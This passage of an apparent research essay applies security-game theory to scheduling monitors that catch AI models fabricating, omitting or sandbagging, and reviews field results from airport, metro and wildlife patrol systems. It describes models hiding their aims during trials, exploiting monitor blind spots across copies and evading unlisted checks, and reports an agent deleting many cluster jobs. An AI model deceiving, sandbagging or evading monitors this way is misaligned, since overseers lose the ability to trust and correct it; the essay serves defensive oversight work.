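| Built for 60% | 65.5%, 34.5% | 4.76 | 5.59 |
| Built for 20% | 56.5%, 43.5% | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| Smallest regret | 64.3%, 35.7% | 4.85 | 5.57 |

The robust plan is a poor choice in this case. It reduces harm by 0.11 units if the low figure is right but increases it by 0.72 if the figure is wrong, so it lowers expected harm only if the developer thinks the low figure is more than about 87% likely. Extra checks with a weak monitor prevent few omissions and leave fewer checks for fabrication. The third plan is a compromise that minimises the largest possible regret, which is the difference between a plan's harm and that of the best plan for the true rates. Its regret is at most 0.09 units.

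Overrating the fabrication monitor does more damage. If it catches 40% of fabrications instead of 80%, the equal-loss plan allows 7.38 units of harm. Running the monitor on every transcript would limit the harm to 6 units, but if the 80% figure was right, that is 1.24 units more than the equal-loss plan would allow. This robust plan is worth using if the developer thinks the 40% figure is more than about 47% likely.

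These differences are also a reason to test the fabrication monitor first. If the developer thinks the high and low figures are equally likely, a test that established which was correct would reduce the average harm by about 0.62 units for the fabrication monitor, but only by about 0.05 for the omission monitor.

If both low figures are possible at once, the robust plan is to drop the omission monitor and always check for fabrication. Several monitors failed together on trained lies, so a developer who finds this plan too cautious and assumes that only one estimate is badly wrong could be mistaken.

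### A model that makes mistakes

Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice in which better options are chosen more often, but not always. If U(f) is the model's expected gain from form f, it chooses that form with probability

q(f) = exp(λ × U(f)) / Σ exp(λ × U(k))

where the sum runs over all forms k. When λ is 0, the model chooses at random, and as λ grows, its choices approach the best response. The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. As *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out, doubling all the payoffs halves the fitted λ. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) puts earlier estimates for people at between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. In the running example, where they run from 0 to 10, this would be 0.4 to 1.6.

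Under the equal-loss plan, the model's expected gain is 4.76 from either fabrication or omission and 4 from underperformance. With λ = 1, it chooses fabrication and omission about 40.5% of the time each and underperformance 19% of the time, so the average harm is 4.61. In a zero-sum game, the model's mistakes can only help the developer. Exploiting them gains little here, since the best plan against λ = 1 lowers the harm only to 4.58.

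Mistakes can be much more damaging when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose again that underperformance is worth 4 to the model but does 20 units of harm to the developer. A perfect chooser never underperforms under the equal-loss plan, so the harm stays at 4.76. A model with λ = 1 still underperforms 19% of the time, which raises the average harm to 7.65.

The best plan against this model puts about 56% of the checks on fabrication, 7% on omission and 37% on underperformance. It makes fabrication and omission more attractive, so the model underperforms only about 4% of the time, and the average harm falls to 6.12. But against a perfect chooser, this plan allows 5.75 units of harm.

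Plans that steer the model by breaking ties are especially fragile. With 1.5 checks per transcript, a developer facing a perfect chooser could keep the harm near 3.78 by making underperformance very slightly less attractive than the other two forms. An imperfect chooser would hardly respond to such a small difference, so it would choose each form about a third of the time and the average harm would be about 8.8. For a model with λ = 1 to choose one form nine times as often as another, its expected gains from the two would have to differ by 2.2 units.

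In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in simulated games where a defender places decoys on a computer network. In one game, the standard plan was predicted to give the defender a payoff of −63 but gave about −80, because the attacker didn't break ties in the defender's favour. Plans that allowed for mistakes did better in all 144 combinations of game, assumed λ and true λ, but in another game the gains were only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77. The standard plan did slightly better against some attackers who concentrated on a single target.

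### Experiments with people and language models

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested such plans on people recruited online. Players chose one of eight gates, knowing that guards protected three. They saw the probability of a guard at each gate, the reward for finding it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. At least 80 people played each version.

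Plans based on quantal response gave the defender a higher average payoff than the maximin plan, which maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, in all seven sets of payoffs. They also beat a plan designed for perfectly rational attackers in six of the seven, with no significant difference in the other. But the maximin plan generally had the best worst-case payoff, so the defender again had to choose between a higher average and a better worst case.

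Some plans left one gate almost unguarded because its reward was only 1 and its penalty was 10, but about 10% of players chose it anyway. A developer who stops checking for a form of deception because it seems unattractive could similarly miss cases where the model tries it.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, compared this approach with MATCH, a robust method that needs no detailed model of the attacker's mistakes. MATCH limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss from it. It had outperformed ordinary quantal response in an earlier study.

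Nguyen and colleagues improved the quantal model by replacing the expected gain with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty. Judging by the weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage put people off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. The new model's predictions fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 test games, compared with 8 for the original.

The table shows how often each method did significantly better over 22 sets of payoffs.

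| Attackers | New quantal plan better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts chose somewhat better than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but were still far from perfect. The new plan's advantage shrank when the attackers or the size of the game changed. In the larger game, it recovered after the researchers fitted new weights to 388 choices. A developer would probably have to refit such a model for each new AI system, using choices that are harder to observe than which gate a player opened.

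Language models also depart from ideal play, but the evidence is scattered and some of it is old. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that models deviated in the same ways as people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, but to a greater degree. After losing at rock-paper-scissors, many models switched moves in one particular way more than 60% of the time. An opponent who noticed such a habit could exploit it.

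In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. When several popular language models entered, people took all the top ten places. The models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped plans. But entries closed in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

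A more recent test, *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026), asked language models to choose computer defences on a limited budget. The models often came close to the best plan when they had an explicit map of the possible attacks. But when they judged other plans, they rated a poor one much higher if it was labelled "optimal".

None of this shows how a model would choose between forms of deception if it knew the coverages. A current model could easily find the best response in the running example, which takes only three short calculations. Its mistakes are more likely to come from wrong beliefs about the monitors or from habits learned in training, such as Mythos 5's persistence with an attack it had begun.

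Quantal response may describe such mistakes badly, because it treats them as random. Copies of a model share the same habits, so a thousand copies might all choose the same inferior form of deception instead of spreading their choices as the formula predicts. Relying on a fitted λ to rule out a very harmful form would therefore be risky.

### Learning what the model wants

A developer who doesn't know the model's aims can plan using only its own harm figures, which limits the harm whatever those aims are. This can be very pessimistic. If underperformance does 20 units of harm, the developer must run the underperformance monitor on every transcript, and the model can still do 10 units of harm by fabricating. The equal-loss plan allows only 4.76 units if underperformance is worth just 4 to the model, but it allows the full 20 if the model prefers underperformance.

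The developer could try to learn the model's aims from its behaviour. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes methods in which the defender commits to a series of carefully chosen plans and observes the attacker's best response to each. Examples include work by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) and by Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014).

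For example, suppose the developer divides one check between fabrication and omission, and the model always takes whichever option is better for it. The model omits information when omission coverage is low and fabricates when it is high. If the model switches at an omission coverage of x and fabrication is worth 10 to it, then omission must be worth (2 + 8x) / (1 − 0.6x). A switch at 34.5% implies that omission is worth 6, and a switch at 50% implies about 8.6. The developer can halve the remaining range with each trial, so ten trials would locate the switch to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

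This assumes that the model's aims stay fixed. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan et al., 2015) uses online learning, which makes no such assumption. These methods are designed to keep the total loss over many rounds close to that of the best single plan chosen with hindsight.

Learning is harder for a developer than for an airport, because an airport usually knows when an attack has happened. If the model switches to omissions that the monitors miss, the developer may see only fewer alarms. The trials would therefore need the same full monitoring as an experiment on displacement, and the model might likewise recognise them as trials.

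### A model that hides its aims

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can pretend to want something else. Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, while the attacker gains 3 from A but only 1 from B.

| | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
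| Attacker behaves truthfully | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attacker pretends A is worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In both rows, the attacker appears indifferent between the targets, and it attacks A. By acting as if A were worth less, the attacker persuades the defender to guard A less often.

Gan and colleagues prove that in a standard security game, no lie serves an attacker better than one that leads the defender to the maximin plan. The defender could have computed that plan without learning anything about the attacker, so a successful lie removes the benefit of learning. In the example, the maximin plan is the even split in the second row.

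The proposed counter is for the defender to commit in advance to a response to each apparent set of preferences. For instance, if the attacker seems to value A and B equally, the defender could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. To keep up the pretence, the attacker would then have to attack B, for an expected gain of 0.51, which is less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving truthfully.

Gan and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best policy when the defender can list all the attacker's possible preferences. When it can't, they propose a simpler policy based on quantal response. If several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the defender randomly chooses which one to steer it towards, favouring those that do the defender less harm. This makes it harder for a lying attacker to count on a particular outcome.

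In simulations with random preferences, ignoring the possibility that the attacker might lie made little difference. It mattered much more when the attacker could plausibly pretend the game was zero-sum. In those cases, the best policy often let the defender do nearly as well as against a truthful attacker.

The theory assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence permanently. But an AI model might behave differently after deployment than it did during trials, whether or not it planned the change. If it had shown no tendency to underperform during the trials, the developer might stop checking for underperformance, and the model could do 20 units of harm. Keeping some coverage of very harmful forms of deception would be safer, regardless of the trial results.

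### Forms of deception that nobody listed

A linear program can limit harm only from forms of deception that have a column in the detection matrix. If the model uses another form, the developer does not know how much harm it does or how often each monitor catches it. Every existing monitor might miss it, in which case it does its full harm however the budget is divided.

Suppose an unlisted form of deception does 8 units of harm and every monitor misses it. With no monitoring, the model prefers fabrication, which does 10. Under the equal-loss plan, it prefers the unlisted form, so monitoring reduces the harm by 2 units instead of the expected 5.24. The developer could have achieved the same reduction by running the fabrication monitor on a quarter of transcripts. The other three-quarters of the budget prevents no further harm, because it only makes the known forms less attractive when the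 model already prefers the unlisted one.

A generalist monitor might help. The one in the earlier example caught 40% of every listed form. The table shows what happens if it also catches 40% of the unlisted form.

| Plan | Worst harm from known forms | Harm from the unlisted form |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication monitor 65.5%, omission monitor 34.5% | 4.76 | 8 |
| Fabrication monitor 37.5%, generalist 62.5% | 4.5 | 6 |
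| Fabrication monitor 16.7%, generalist 83.3% | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The second plan is better than the first on both counts. The third is best if an unlisted form worth 8 exists, but allows 0.83 units more harm than the second if it doesn't. These results depend on the assumed 40%, which the developer can't measure for a form it hasn't thought of. If the true figure is 10%, the unlisted form causes 7.33 units of harm under the third plan.

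The developer can roughly estimate how well a monitor handles new forms of deception by leaving one known form out of its training data and then testing the monitor on that form. In a similar test, Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors did much worse on new types of lie. Such tests may still overestimate the monitor's performance, because a strategic model would look for the forms that the monitor handles worst rather than typical new ones.

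Random human review is better for discovering new forms of deception than for preventing them. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 transcripts contain the unlisted form, and that people read a random 1,000 of every 100,000 and recognise half the cases they see. Each case has a 0.5% chance of detection, but the reviewers have a 39% chance of finding at least one case in the first 100,000 transcripts and a 92% chance in the first 500,000. One find may be enough to add a column to the matrix, build a monitor and search the stored transcripts.

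Reviewers should choose these transcripts without regard to alarms, because flagged transcripts mostly contain what the monitors already detect. Finding no deception is only weak reassurance. If people read 1,000 random transcripts and find none, the usual 95% upper confidence limit is still about 300 cases per 100,000, and that limit covers only deception they would recognise.

The reserve also takes resources from other checks. If a tenth of the monitoring budget goes to random review, the worst-case harm from the known forms rises from 4.76 to about 5.01, ignoring the few cases that the reviewers catch. That increase seems reasonable when the list of forms is new or the model has just changed. It would be harder to justify if years of careful review had found nothing outside the list.

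Once someone has identified a trick, a simple warning can help. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) ran a simulation in which language models defended an area against drones, some of them disguised as birds. The stronger of the two models tested stopped pursuing disguised intruders in about 60% of decisions. Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt cut that rate to between 0% and 25%.

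Neither a generalist nor human review protects against a form of deception that both consistently miss. As in the airport program GUARDS, a developer could add a column for deception that evades every monitor. All its detection rates would be zero, so reallocating checks would not reduce its harm. The developer would have to limit what an undetected deception can do, for example by withholding permissions or independently verifying results before anyone relies on them.

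## What happened when agencies used these schedules?

A real schedule has to work even if staff run late or dislike the plan, and even if offenders don't behave as its designers assumed in simulations. Besides the airport program GUARDS, Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, and its partners developed five systems that agencies have used or tried in the field.

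| System | Who used it | What it randomises | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR (from 2007) | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | Checkpoints that alternated between roads |
| IRIS (from 2009) | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Which flights carry marshals | Schedules by human experts |
| PROTECT (from 2011) | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in ports | Patrols planned by people |
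| TRUSTS (trial in 2013) | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Ticket inspections on the metro | Patrols planned by people |
| PAWS (from the mid-2010s) | Rangers in Uganda, Cambodia and elsewhere | Patrols that look for poachers' snares | Rangers' usual patrols |

Fare-dodging and poaching happen often enough to count, so the last two systems provide most of the useful evidence.

### Why the evidence is scarce

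Terrorist attacks are so rare that the effect of even a very good schedule would be hard to detect in the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airport suffers one attack every 20 years on average and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 61% under the old schedule and 78% under the new one, so ten years without an attack are weak evidence of an improvement. The airport would need to go 60 years without an attack before the chance of such a run under the old schedule fell to 5%.

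*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes further problems with a trial that switches between old and new schedules. The trial might have to run for six months to a year while everything else that affects security, from passenger numbers to world politics, stayed the same. Attackers also react to what they have observed over time, so switching schedules would itself change their behaviour.

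Agencies and researchers have therefore relied on several kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Simulations can check that the software finds a good plan, but only against the attacker that the designers imagined.
2. Experts know things that the model leaves out, but when attacks are rare they seldom learn whether their judgement was right.
3. In red-team exercises, people play the attacker and may find gaps that the designers missed. They don't face the risks that a real attacker does.
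4. Counts of offenders caught before and after a change involve real offenders, but other things may have changed at the same time.
5. Controlled trials compare two schedules under conditions that are as similar as possible.

Even an accurate count of the people caught can be a misleading measure of how well a schedule works. Suppose inspectors catch a tenth of 100 fare-dodgers. If a new schedule doubles that share, and half of the fare-dodgers start buying tickets as a result, the inspectors still catch ten people. A rise in the count can mean either better inspections or more offences. A developer who counts the alarms from a deception monitor has the same problem.

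### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Tambe told Lo in *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the airport had six inbound roads and eight terminals, but too few officers and dog teams to cover them all. The police were most worried about a bomb in a vehicle. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that before ARMOR, a checkpoint active one day would be inactive the next. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on a road could therefore expect that road to have none the following day.

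ARMOR computes the best mixed strategy against several types of attacker and draws each schedule from it. The police began using ARMOR for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November.

Jain and colleagues compared the offences found at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR with those found in 2008. Drug offences rose from 4 to 30, nearly a tenfold increase in the monthly rate. But the number of checkpoints varied over this period, and Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions. The drivers with drugs may not have studied the checkpoints at all, so these catches are poor evidence of how a terrorist would respond.

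In simulations using the airport's game models, the defender's average payoff was 1.11 with three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR and −1.47 with six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. This suggests that weighting terminals by importance can help more than doubling the number of teams, provided that the payoffs and the simulated attacker are realistic.

Senior police officers were enthusiastic about ARMOR. Erroll Southers, the assistant chief, told a Congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, and gave ARMOR part of the credit. Southers knew the airport well, but he had no attacks to check this opinion against.

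### Air marshals

Scheduling air marshals is harder than placing checkpoints because each marshal's flights must form a round trip, with enough time between flights. IRIS began limited use on international flights in October 2009. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, with 2,571 flights, random schedules that ignored the flights' importance did 19% worse than schedules from the game-theoretic method. The simulation used real flight data but hypothetical payoffs.

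The air marshals evaluated IRIS before adopting it but did not disclose the details. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that the TSA also evaluated the system, independently of the researchers, and found it useful. Tambe (2022) states in *Game Theory and Security*, a set of lecture slides, that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months, and cites a 2009 document from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Tambe presents this as a test of the quality of the schedules, and it does not measure how many attacks the marshals prevented.

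The GAO reported in 2017 that the TSA had no information on how well air marshals deter attacks, although deterrence is their main purpose. The TSA also had no such data for its other aviation security measures. IRIS may well make better use of the marshals than a human scheduler would, but without data on deterrence nobody can work out how much safety this adds.

### Coast Guard patrols

A PROTECT schedule specifies when a patrol boat sets out, which sites it visits and what the crew does at each one. Its quantal response model allows for attackers who make mistakes. The Coast Guard started using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011 and then in New York. A later version plans escorts for ferries, which are harder to protect because they move.

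Perrault and colleagues report that Boston's patrols became less predictable, and Tambe's slides give a 350% increase in the defender's expected payoff. That payoff is calculated from a model of the attacker, so the patrols improved according to the model, whether or not any real attacker noticed. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port after it adopted PROTECT, although it added no boats. The new patrols may have detected more of the activity, or the activity itself may have increased.

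Tambe and colleagues write that the evaluation also included a red team, a group of mock attackers who analysed the patrols from an adversary's point of view. Such a group can judge whether the patrols leave obvious gaps, but can only guess how a terrorist group would weigh the risk.

Craig Baldwin, a programme manager at the Coast Guard's research centre, told USC Viterbi Magazine that the centre thought PROTECT had made an attack less likely because the patrols were now random. But that reason would also apply to simpler forms of randomisation. According to the magazine, the Coast Guard randomises patrols at most of its 361 ports, far more than the few that used PROTECT.

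### Ticket inspections on the Los Angeles metro

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), by one of the developers, describes TRUSTS as the only system in this group that was "truly evaluated in the field". At the time, passengers on the Los Angeles metro could board without passing a ticket barrier, and officers checked tickets on trains and in stations. Tambe and colleagues cite an estimate that fare-dodging cost the metro $5.6 million a year.

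The first version gave officers a fixed list of trains and stations. They could rarely finish it, because they had to write citations, help passengers or wait for late trains. Once they missed a train, the rest of the list was useless. The developers switched to a Markov decision process, a model that covers every combination of place and time the officers might be in. The resulting plan gives probabilities for the next step from each combination, so delayed officers can get a new schedule on a phone that starts from where they are.

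In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues simulated the effect of delays on another line. The simulated passengers dodged the fare whenever the expected fine was less than the $1.50 ticket.

| Plan | Fare-dodging with no delays | Fare-dodging with a 5% chance of delay at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, abandoned after a delay | 11.2% | 74.3% |
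| Fixed list, followed by arbitrary steps after a delay | 11.2% | 43.9% |
| Markov plan | About 11% | Barely higher |
| Every step chosen with equal probability | About 80% | About 80% |

The sudden increases occur partly because the simulated passengers all calculate perfectly. A small drop in inspections can push the expected fine for many of them just below the price of a ticket, so they all stop paying at once. Real passengers would probably react more gradually. The results still suggest that a plan that barely deters offenders can fail badly if staff do slightly less than it requires.

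The field trial took place on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations, on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days. On the other 10, they followed schedules in which every possible next step was equally likely. The officers didn't know which kind they had. Both kinds could adapt to delays, and the officers could ask for a new schedule if they thought another place would be more productive.

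| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedules | Equal-probability schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| Total caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Caught, as a share of those checked | 16.0% | 15.7% |

Officers caught about 63% more people with the game-theoretic schedules than with the equal-probability ones, and the difference was statistically significant. This was even though the officers used their own judgement to improve the equal-probability schedules on eight of the ten days, and never did so with the game-theoretic ones.

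But officers caught almost the same share of the passengers they checked under both kinds of schedule, so nearly all of the advantage came from checking more people. Unlike the other schedules, the game-theoretic ones took account of passenger numbers and sent officers to busier trains and stations. A fixed plan that always covered the busiest places might have done just as well for three weeks. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had no time to test it.

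Delle Fave and colleagues also point out that passengers had too little time to learn the new pattern of inspections. The trial therefore couldn't measure deterrence or show whether fare-dodgers moved to less-watched trains. The statistics also deserve some caution, because the analysis treated each half-hour as an independent observation. Half-hours from the same patrol share the same officers and day, and there were only 21 patrols.

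A short trial of deception monitors could mislead a developer in the same way. In the running example, always checking for fabrication beats the equal-loss plan until the model adapts, then does worse. A developer who ended the trial too early would therefore choose the wrong plan. To avoid this, the developer has to run the trial long enough for the model to respond, or tell the model the coverages at the start.

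Tambe's slides also report a test with 90 officers on Los Angeles trains, in which TRUSTS outperformed a schedule made by human experts. The schedules were compared using security scores on 12 questions, so the test measured judgements of security rather than effects on offenders.

### Snares in wildlife parks

Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda covers almost 4,000 square kilometres and at one point had only 60 rangers. Rangers there remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they find them, so PAWS has far more data on offenders than an airport does.

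PAWS divides a park into one-kilometre squares and uses features such as animal density, slope and past patrols to predict where poachers will set snares. It then plans patrols that should find as many snares as possible. Unlike ARMOR, which assumes that attackers always choose their best option, PAWS learns from past cases how poachers behave.

An early version was only partly successful. One reason was that a ranger can walk past a snare without seeing it. If a short patrol finds only a quarter of the snares in a square, three-quarters of the squares that contain one snare will look clean. A later version trains separate classifiers for different amounts of patrolling, so that a quick patrol that finds nothing is treated as weaker evidence of a clean square than a thorough one. A developer's records of past deception have the same weakness, because a check that found no deception may have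 missed it.

In the first field test, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park visited two rarely patrolled areas that PAWS predicted were poaching hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In a larger test, rangers spent eight months in 27 areas, some with high predicted risk and some with low. Perrault and colleagues report that the rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones.

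This is good evidence that PAWS can predict where snares are, since the comparison accounts for how far the rangers walked. It doesn't compare PAWS with the patrols rangers would have planned themselves, and it can't show whether poaching fell or poachers moved elsewhere.

According to Tambe's slides, rangers at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, up from 101 a month in 2018, and they found 1,000 in March 2021 alone. These are raw counts, so longer patrols or more poaching could explain part of the increase. Removing the snares presumably saved animals either way. But if PAWS had deterred many poachers, the number of snares should eventually have fallen.

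### The claim of $100 million in savings

A profile of Tambe by Harvard's Mittal South Asia Institute (2022) repeats a common claim that this research has saved US agencies more than $100 million. The claim probably comes from benefit-cost analyses by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results.

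| System | Cost of the project | Median estimate of net benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | $304 |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | $51 |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | $28 |

In his slides, Tambe gives similar figures for ARMOR and PROTECT under the heading "Savings" and mentions a larger benefit for IRIS. The ARMOR and PROTECT figures total only about $65 million. If these analyses are the source, the claim of over $100 million depends on IRIS, the system with the least public evidence about its effects.

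"Savings" is also a loose description, because the figures are model estimates, not amounts that agencies cut from their budgets. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues class ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving, but PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability. They describe the analyses as accurate to an order of magnitude, and note that it is hard to estimate how well an agency was doing before it adopted a new tool.

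Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, explain how to value better security without knowing how many attacks it prevents. Their method assumes that decisions about security are rational and uses existing spending to value a relative improvement. Roughly, if an agency spends $10 million a year on patrols, the protection must be worth at least that much, and a tool that provides 10% more protection for the same money is worth about $1 million a year. The result depends on both the assumption of rationality and the 10% estimate, and Farrow and von Winterfeldt acknowledge large uncertainties about how much any tool reduces risk.

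CREATE also had a stake in the results. It had helped to fund the research, as *GUARDS and PROTECT* (An, Pita and colleagues, 2011) acknowledges, and Tambe was one of CREATE's principal investigators. Its analyses passed peer review, but it selected the 25 projects itself, and all of them had benefits greater than their costs.

### Schedules that staff can follow

ARMOR lets officers require or forbid a checkpoint, because they sometimes have good reasons to depart from a schedule, such as a tip about a particular road. In an example from Pita, Jain and colleagues, the police can run two of three possible checkpoints, A, B and C. The best plan might run A and B on 70% of days, A and C on 15%, and B and C on 15%. If an officer always forbids C, the police run A and B every day, and the schedule is no longer random. ARMOR warns users when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one,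 but lets them decide.

Jain and colleagues report that the airport police chose not to change ARMOR's schedules. The metro officers also left the game-theoretic schedules alone. They seem to have overridden the other schedules mainly when they expected to catch few people. That could become a problem for a plan meant to deter, which has to send officers to some places where they will catch almost nobody, because offenders would move there if officers never came. Staff who judge a schedule by how many people they catch may skip those visits.

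The first dog-patrol schedules at the airport were so detailed that officers disliked them, and the officers responded better to looser ones. Jain and colleagues also found that the police accepted ARMOR more readily because it presented schedules in a familiar spreadsheet.

Even staff who want to follow a plan start making mistakes when they have to manage too many different schedules. According to *The price of usability* (Mc Carthy, Laan and colleagues, 2018), the Coast Guard limited the number of schedules for the boats that protect the Staten Island Ferry for this reason.

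Mc Carthy and colleagues let the defender cap the number of schedules at k, then look for the best k schedules and how often to use each. They define the price of usability as the defender's payoff from the best unlimited plan divided by the payoff from the best plan with k schedules. Finding the best limited plan is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games where the unlimited plan is easy to compute. In their simulations of airport screening, the price of usability was usually low.

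A few schedules can sometimes give the same coverage as many. If two guards protect four equally valuable gates, choosing at random among all six pairs of gates covers each gate half the time. Tossing a coin to decide whether to guard gates 1 and 2 or gates 3 and 4 gives the same coverage with only two schedules. But with a single guard, any plan limited to two schedules leaves two gates that are never guarded. Using few schedules also makes leaks more damaging.

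### Which systems are still in use?

In June 2016 Tambe told Route Fifty that agencies were still using all the applications (*Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*, 2016). PROTECT was then running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by Tambe's former students. Route Fifty's *L.A. County Sheriff Is Boosting Metro Security With Prescriptive Analytics* (2016) reported that the Los Angeles County Sheriff was using Armorway's software to schedule deputies on the metro.

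Some agencies have since stopped using these schedules. Perrault and colleagues write that the airport police kept ARMOR for about ten years, which would be until about 2017, and Tambe's slides list PROTECT as running from 2011 to 2017. IRIS was still scheduling air marshals in 2020, but more recent public information is hard to find.

PAWS is the most likely to be widely used. Its developers have been building it into SMART, a record-keeping tool that more than 800 protected areas have adopted, though an area that uses SMART doesn't necessarily plan its patrols with PAWS. By 2022, Tambe listed PAWS sites in seven countries.

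These systems need continuing work even when the mathematics stays the same. Five years after ARMOR's launch, Tambe told Lo that its data on passenger numbers and other patterns at the airport needed updating. Looking back on the early projects in the 2022 slides, Tambe writes that the researchers should have agreed an end date for their own involvement. He also writes that in Mumbai the group could plan police checkpoints for a network of 20,000 roads in under 20 minutes, but had not worked closely enough with the police to earn their trust.

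## What would a monitoring schedule for an AI system look like?

The closest published proposal is a short paper by Kim and colleagues, including Tambe, whose group developed the airport and coast guard systems. It describes uses for security games at three stages of a model's life cycle but contains no experiments.

A developer could use game theory to plan audits of its training data. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model on those judgements. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting 1–5% of the judgements can change what a model says. Auditors would recheck a random sample of judgements, checking more often where a corrupted one would do more damage. That damage is hard to estimate, especially if several raters collude or the data change over time.

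Before release, a developer could use a game to divide reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine. The payoffs would have to give enough weight to rare disasters, which an average error rate can hide. People, small language models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and Kim and colleagues know of no unified way to represent them in a game. A detection matrix partly solves this problem, at least where someone can measure the detection rates.

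After release, a company with several models could use game theory to decide which model handles each task. An attack in this game would be a failure, or a malicious prompt, on a task assigned to a weak model. The company would have to learn each model's weaknesses during use, and new kinds of failure could quickly change the payoffs.

Kim and colleagues treat people and institutions, not the model, as the strategic players, so they don't have to argue about whether models have aims. But they don't consider how the game changes when the attacker is software that the defender owns and runs in thousands of copies.

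### Airports and AI systems compared

| | Airport | AI deployment | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker see the draw? | Often, because officers and dogs are visible | Not if the developer draws after the work is done | Random checks keep their full value |
| Number of attempts | Usually one | Possibly thousands a week | Small chances of detection add up |
| Copies of one attacker | None | Many at once, with the same habits | One blind spot can affect every copy |
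| Resources per check | Staff time and delays for passengers | Computing time, and staff time for alarms | Cheap monitors can run on everything |
| Checking again later | Rarely possible | Possible while the logs exist | New monitors can search old work |
| Knowledge of payoffs | Rough estimates of casualties and of attackers' aims | Rough estimates of harm, and little knowledge of the model's aims | Plans should rely on the developer's own harm figures |

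Most of these differences help the developer. The developer can also test its monitoring on the model itself as often as it likes, which no airport can do with a real attacker, although the model may recognise the test.

Scheduling monitoring is harder for an AI developer than for an airport because a model can run as many copies and its goals are harder to infer. A smuggler who finds a gap in an airport's checks has to use it himself or tell someone else, but if one copy of a model words its reports in a way that a monitor misses, the other copies probably do the same without communicating. An airport can also reasonably assume that a terrorist wants casualties, whereas a developer may not know whether its model wants anything at all.

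### Listing the work and the harms

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 17,000 tasks a week in coding, research and customer work. The company first needs a complete list of its agents, because a schedule can't cover work that nobody logs. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

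Next, the company lists the forms of deception, and it could start from a published list of threats. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), DeepMind's list has three categories: loss of control, work sabotage and direct harm. Work sabotage includes quietly degrading safety research, which is a kind of deliberate underperformance.

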